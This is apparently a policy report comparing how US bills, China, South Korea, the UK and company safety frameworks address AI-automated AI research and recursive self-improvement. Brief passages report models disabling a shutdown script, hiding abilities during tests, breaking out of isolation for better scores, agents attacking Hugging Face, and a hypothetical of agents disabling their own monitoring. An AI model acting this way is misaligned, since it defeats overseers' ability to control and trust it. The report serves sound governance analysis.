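Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a single, clear national law would protect the public while supporting innovation and American leadership in AI. Many in the industry want to avoid complying with a complicated patchwork of state rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

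The patchwork of state frontier safety laws is not very complicated so far, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar. A company that complies with one has done most of what the others require, though future laws could diverge. CSIS' *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that match industry practice had become law.

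A better argument for national rules is that a state's law may not cover research that a company does entirely outside the state. A federal law would apply across the country, and federal agencies can use classified information that a state office may never see. This supports having a federal law but doesn't justify overriding state laws, because Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it.

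The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have chosen that approach. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state law would be a "generational mistake" because states had acted when Congress stalled. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican representative from Texas, also opposes an override, which he called a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

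The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its override of state law was broad enough to make it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the override and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

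Even the narrower version would displace most of SB 53, and its timing is a serious flaw. The override would apply as soon as the bill became law, because the text sets no later date. But large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, while the federal ones would not start until March 2028. A state could argue that the override covers only "new" obligations and so spares existing laws, but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. Congress could easily close this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement starts.

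States would keep some powers. The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not clearly fall under any of the three subjects. A state could not manage catastrophic risk by requiring outside approval before a training run, but it might be able to limit automated research directly, because the list does not mention such limits.

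In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

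The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along of the recent House proposals. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan listed no later action as of September. Trahan published proposed revisions on 19 November, which would become part of the bill only if a committee or the House adopted them. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has been before the Senate for more than a year without passing.

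The other three proposals are at an earlier stage. The Great American AI Act was only ever a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has replaced its frontier provisions. The Senate negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a drafting session before the August recess to focus on child safety, and said in September that the committee might hold one. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors were asking experts for comments in November, so they will probably introduce it in the new Congress.

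## China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Of these three countries, only China has a binding rule that clearly covers AI research before a model is released, and under that rule a committee inside the company approves most projects. South Korea has had safety duties for very large models since January 2026 but has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models and tests them by agreement with their developers.

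| Question | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover internal research use? | Yes, if the project may pose ethical risks | Probably not, unless the developer also provides the model to others | No |
| When must the company reassess? | When risks change, with a follow-up review generally at least once a year | Throughout the system's life cycle | No legal duty |
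| What does the state get to see? | Annual reports from ethics committees, and details of projects on a high-risk list | Reports from developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Whatever companies agree to share |

### China's rules for public services

China's best-known AI rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), regulate services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use the technology without serving that public. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* described this as a carve-out for research and internal applications. A laboratory could therefore use its models to build better ones for years, and the measures would not apply until it offered a service to the mainland public.

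A company that runs a public chatbot has duties for the chatbot, but its research agents would probably fall outside the measures, which regulate services. The national standard on basic safety requirements, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also concerns services.

### Ethics review before a project starts

Newer rules apply much earlier. In April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

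Before such a project starts, its leader must apply to the company's ethics committee. The application includes the research plan, the algorithms, the data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers, among other things, whether people can intervene in the system and whether logs make its work traceable. The project leader must promptly report changes in risk. The committee generally follows up at least every 12 months and can suspend or end the work.

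On paper, this is a stronger control than any now in force in the EU or the United States, where companies don't need approval to start a research project. Geopolitechs compares it to the regulation of medical research. In practice, it may do little to slow automated AI research.

The first is scope. A project to automate debugging of training code does not obviously threaten anyone's dignity or health, and the company first decides whether it needs a review. A regulator could argue that an agent that can launch training runs might escape control and so endanger life, but the measures do not mention self-improvement.

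The other reason is that the committee works for the company whose project it is judging. The measures require companies to ensure that the committee can act independently, but government-organised experts check its decision only if the project is on a special list. The list covers systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion; and "highly autonomous" decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks. A research agent might fit the last category, though the drafters were more likely thinking of vehicles or hospitals. Ministries can change the list at any time, so China could bring automated AI research under expert review without passing a new law. Listed projects also get a follow-up at least every six months in most cases, and a new review if their risks change significantly.

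The state learns much less about unlisted projects. Companies must register their committees on a national platform and file annual reports on the committees' work, but they must register individual projects only if those projects are listed. Enforcement is at an early stage. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis for European standards bodies, notes that the measures have no penalties of their own and rely on older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the government is first testing the system in provinces that host national AI pilot zones.

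### Self-improvement in China's safety framework

Chinese officials have written about self-accelerating development more directly than most Western lawmakers have, though only in guidance. On 14 September 2026, the national standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control.

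This concern has grown with each edition. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The new edition also describes reported incidents, such as models disabling a shutdown script, hiding their abilities during tests, and breaking out of isolation to enter real systems in search of better test scores. The last example fits the July attack on Hugging Face, although the framework names no company.

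The framework includes preventing loss of control among its five principles and provides safety guidelines for model research and development. None of it is mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told an interviewer that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Chinese companies depend heavily on their regulators' goodwill, so the framework may well carry more weight than a voluntary code would elsewhere.

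In May, the internet regulator and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has advocated. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

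There is little sign yet that this concern will lead to limits on research. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but as jacquesthibs (2026) pointed out in *Trump on superintelligence*, it did not call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### Chinese proposals for grading self-improvement

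The most detailed Chinese plan for limiting recursive self-improvement is a newspaper column with no official status, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself", July 2026). The column criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they focus on a model's capabilities and on catastrophic risk. It proposes regulating the research loop itself instead, and sorts AI research into five tiers.

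| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restricted resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
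| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development in principle; top-level security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

Alongside the tiers, four "gates" would limit an AI system's authority to modify itself, control its access to key resources, stop it from judging its own changes, and require human approval of every major change before deployment. The column also calls for tamper-proof logs, access for outside bodies and liability insurance.

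Unlike the Californian and European rules, the tiers would apply directly to the automation, whether or not anyone could foresee a disaster. Anthropic's April experiment, in which agents designed every experiment, would probably belong in tier 3. Moving from tier 3 to tier 4 depends on how much of the research AI does, which is hard to measure. Companies would also have a strong incentive to report a share just under half.

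In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a research paper with their own five-level map of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The paper is not binding.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI, which a government decree defines as systems trained with a total of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). South Korea's compute threshold is the same as California's, but South Korea has no revenue test.

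Companies with such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life cycle, and report on what they have done. The life-cycle wording is useful for regulating automated research because it suggests that assessing a system before release is not enough. But it does not specify which changes, such as a new tool or a jump in the pace of research, should prompt another assessment.

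The Act probably does not cover a model used only in-house. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, or that use AI in products and services they offer. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself would have a good argument that it does neither. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US government's International Trade Administration, likewise treats the law as a matter of market entry and advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch in Korea. If a company provides a model there, the life-cycle duties could extend to its internal use of the same model, though this reading is less certain.

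The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Park (2026). That is roughly a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation in California. The government has also postponed the fines. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* promised a grace period of at least one year, so the earliest they could begin is 22 January 2027.

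Reports conflict on whether the ministry can investigate during the grace period. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, while AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still inspect companies, demand data and suspend services. Both could be right if the ministry has kept its legal powers but promised not to use some of them yet. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry describes the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". For now, a developer that ignored the safety duties would risk little beyond damage to its reputation.

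### The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

The UK government has more technical expertise in frontier AI than most governments, but no legal power to apply it to a company that refuses to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models and researches their risks but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

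AISI gets substantial access by agreement. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. But companies can decide which models AISI sees, and when. They have no duty to reveal models they use only for their own research, or to provide the logs that would show how much of that research AI now does.

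In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, AISI warned that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It said the extent of this process was highly uncertain, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

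The UK's governing Labour Party has promised AI legislation for more than two years. Its 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. But the government's programme for the current session of Parliament, announced on 13 May 2026, did not include an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

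UK ministers have sounded more willing to legislate since the summer. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. These changes may not cover AI research, because their stated aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go. Burnham now wants an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

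The Commons committee is more specific, identifying ten gaps in British rules, including no controls on internal use and training, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to halt deployment. It also acknowledges that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, a limit that no British law could easily remove.

### Moving research between countries

Suppose a company has its headquarters in San Francisco and research offices in Paris, London, Seoul and Shanghai. It uses an unreleased model to run experiments for its next one.

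The easiest move would be from Paris to London. The case for applying the EU's AI Act to an unreleased model depends mainly on the model having users in the EU, so it largely disappears if the company gives access only to its London staff. Britain has no equivalent duty. The company might only need to change who can log in, without moving any chips or employees.

This would work less well for a model the company also sells in Europe, because a company that has signed the EU code must still cover the model's research use in its report to the AI Office.

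Moving models out of California would achieve less, because SB 53's tests do not depend on where a company runs them. A San Francisco company would probably still have to report on agents it runs in London, although no court has decided how far the law reaches. New York's law will be easier to avoid because it covers only models with a link to the state.

China's ethics measures apply to research conducted inside the country, so moving a project from Shanghai to London would end its ethics review, and moving one to Shanghai could start a review. If staff in Shanghai direct AI agents on servers abroad, it is unclear where the research takes place. Other laws, such as export controls on advanced chips, could restrict a project's relocation.

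A company would gain little by moving research into or out of Seoul. Moore notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act also applies to foreign companies. Coverage depends mainly on whether the company provides the model in Korea, and a model it provides nowhere is probably outside the Act.

Of the five sites, London is therefore the one where a company could automate its research with the fewest legal duties. If its AI agents there disabled their own monitoring, the company would not have to tell the British government. It might still have to tell California, but only if the episode met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

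## Company safety frameworks: thresholds for automated AI research

A company that automates its research in London has few legal duties there, but it may have made voluntary commitments. Most leading developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for automated AI research, although none of the laws described so far requires one.

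### Whether the law enforces these promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they largely write themselves, and similar rules take effect in New York and Illinois in January. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

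A company can have more than one framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains its threshold for automated research, but a footnote leaves statutory definitions such as California's to "separate compliance frameworks". In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The risk tiers in that document cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not self-improvement, which has its own category in the company's older and more detailed *Preparedness Framework*.

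A company could therefore ignore its threshold for automated research without clearly breaking SB 53, if the threshold was not part of the framework it published under the statute. The first step in finding out whether a particular promise is binding is to check whether the compliance document includes it or whether it appears only in the voluntary one.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's.

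| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff, or AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automation | "High": AI works like a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher. "Critical": AI research is fully automated |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of all critical AI development, security research, alignment tests and risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
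| Must development halt? | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Can competitors' conduct loosen the promise? | Yes | Yes |

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met by "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely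 to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a year's gain would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

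Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to move to what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This is a sensible safeguard for automated research, since people could not read that many logs themselves. But none of the planned measures it lists requires the company to slow down.

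The policy also sets out tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even top-tier states and insiders, including the chief executive, could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

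Anthropic's promises to delay are in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

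These promises do not cover what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two scenarios, but it does not promise to do so.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions about risk. They report these decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's plans to sell shares to the public, the trust's independence is limited because the founders and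 employees together can overrule it.

OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation-sized model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

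OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is the clearest promise to stop development in either company's policy. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, notes that the framework never defines which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a halt would last, and OpenAI could end it by writing a standard it already meets.

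OpenAI can also loosen its requirements in response to competitors. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company added this option in April 2025 for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To use it, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Because the option depends on a release, it does not obviously cover a rival that automates its research in private.

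### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two capability levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At both levels, the framework calls for stronger security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models at these levels.

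Meta's February 2025 framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's August 2025 framework covers malicious use and loss of control. Neither has a threshold for automated AI research. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that includes uncontrolled autonomous AI research among its main risks. It uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

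### How the promises to pause have changed

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress. The promise to pause remained in place after both changes.

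In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the unconditional promise. It argued mainly that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

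The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A single company's pause could easily achieve little if its rivals were only months behind. But the old promise also put pressure on Anthropic to prepare its safeguards in time, because it would have had to pause if they were late. The new policy relies on public goals and reputation to create that pressure.

The rewrite also removed the lower research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic removed the threshold as its models approached it. In the company's defence, crossing it would have required a written case about how Anthropic was managing the risk of misaligned models, and the company had already begun to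 publish such reports.

Anthropic has revised the remaining threshold twice since then. In April, it clarified that the doubling referred to the overall rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but automated research made up the difference, AI would account for half the progress and the threshold would still not be met. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend might continue as it is. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

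OpenAI has changed its commitment less. Its first framework, from December 2023, already barred further development of a model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 revision dropped the distinction between low and medium risk and added research categories such as evading safeguards and self-replication, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It kept self-improvement as a main category. The revision weakened the framework most by allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals.

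### What Anthropic has found about its own models

Until November 2026, Anthropic consistently reported that its models had not reached the threshold, but with decreasing confidence. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff and that AI had not yet caused a dramatic acceleration. It considered Opus 5 about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. In June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

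Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covered an unreleased model that the company called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and that the company did not slow development broadly. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, so the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident about this than before.

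METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report, along with extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

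METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compared the documents, the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Because 1.97 is so close to two, the answer could depend on small choices about the baseline.

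Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its share sale. On 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

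As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's research as a whole. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the evidence for the filing's conclusion.

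Oddly, investors learned this from a prospectus before the public could read it in a safety document. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. The filing may also be the statement with the most legal force, because US securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in such documents. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December but still listed version 3.4 as current.

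### What OpenAI has found

OpenAI recently announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, and using it for self-improvement too would make a big difference.

OpenAI's application of the cyber threshold had already caused confusion in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

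Outsiders have had less opportunity to check OpenAI's judgement on self-improvement than on other tracked risks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators, including the American and British government institutes, for biology, hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). The critique found none for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one.

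The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September may meet the High threshold, since its abilities seem at least close to those of a mid-career engineering assistant. OpenAI could reply that the system still needs a lot of supervision, but human assistants need supervision too. If a company gave every researcher such an intern, it is hard to see why it would not have reached High, unless interventions took up most of the time the system saved.

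### The same doubling under each framework

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated from internal data and capability scores that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate had a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

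Anthropic's threshold almost exactly matches METR's central estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A stricter reader could say that a range starting at 1.3 does not establish a doubling, or that Anthropic's baseline should be its fastest period without significant AI help, which may not match METR's baseline. Anthropic's own determination avoids much of this dispute because the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling.

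Even so, it is unclear how much the determination requires of Anthropic. Anthropic must get a full external review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. But the policy defines "highly capable" in terms of a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named a model that does. Anthropic could argue that the review duty has not started, although this would defeat much of the purpose of acting on expectations. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show whether Anthropic treats the duty as having started.

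The promises to delay also cover models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", so an expected doubling could plausibly make them relevant. However, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor had contained the risk. The first is hard to show because OpenAI is also making progress in automating research, and the second because Anthropic cannot observe its competitors' internal work. The likely result is closer monitoring, more security work and more reporting, with no duty to slow down.

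Suppose OpenAI had the same rate of progress. Its example of a Critical speed-up is a model generation taking four weeks, a fifth of the original time, which implies that a generation originally took 20 weeks. A generation would take 10 weeks at double the rate and almost seven at the top of METR's range. Neither is fast enough to require a halt under this test. OpenAI's progress could run at four times its 2024 rate for a year without meeting the test.

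The speed-up would still be relevant to the High threshold, but only as evidence of how much AI was helping researchers. To meet the threshold, OpenAI would have to find that this help was equivalent to giving each researcher a good engineering assistant. It would then have to strengthen security, but could continue development.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to Anthropic's because it also refers to the pace of AI progress. A doubling caused mainly by Google DeepMind's own models would probably count as a substantial acceleration. The company would then have to strengthen security and conduct a safety review of large-scale internal use. Under Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks, the same doubling would have no direct consequence, although xAI might consider it as part of its work on loss of control.

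A doubled rate could therefore lead to a new monitoring programme at Anthropic, a security upgrade at Google DeepMind, and possibly nothing at OpenAI or Meta. These differences come from how the frameworks are worded, since the underlying risk would be much the same. Comparing companies by whether they have "crossed their red line" is therefore misleading. Anthropic has crossed its own partly because the line is lower than OpenAI's Critical level, and crossing it requires less of the company.

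### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

Companies choose the thresholds, decide whether they have crossed them, and can change them. In November, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic of abandoning its promises to pause and removing key "tripwires" while racing towards recursive self-improvement. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argued that the company should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws on its competitors.

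The statement is partisan, but its basic criticism is hard to dismiss. Every important change to Anthropic's promise to pause has weakened it, and the biggest came as the company was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached its research threshold. OpenAI still promises to halt, but only at a level so extreme that a great deal of self-accelerating development could happen first.

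The best defence of company frameworks is that they rest on more direct evidence. Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff, and no regulator receives anything comparable. Without the policy's threshold, Anthropic might never have had to tell anyone that it expected the pace of AI progress to double, because none of the statutes uses such a measure.

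Company frameworks are also much faster to update than laws. Anthropic noticed a flaw in its threshold in spring 2026 and had corrected it by July, while a change to California's compute threshold has to go through the legislature. This speed is useful because even specialists disagree about what to measure. But a company under commercial pressure can weaken its promises just as quickly.

Independent review would preserve most of these benefits and address some of the problems. Anthropic has gone further here than the law requires, but METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This concern is legitimate, since publishing the details could speed up the race, but it is also a good reason to give a regulator the unredacted report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust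 could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

Outside reviewers would still judge the company against its own definitions. Regulators could reduce this problem without writing every technical detail into law. They could require each large developer to have a threshold for automated research, explain in advance what evidence would show that it had been crossed, and wait a set period before weakening the threshold. SB 53 has no such waiting period.

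## Measuring acceleration and deciding when to assess again

A threshold for automated research is only useful if someone can tell when a company has crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but a company can hand much of its work to AI without getting better models any sooner. Measuring the models themselves is more direct, but companies don't share much of that evidence with outsiders.

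### Code and research done by AI

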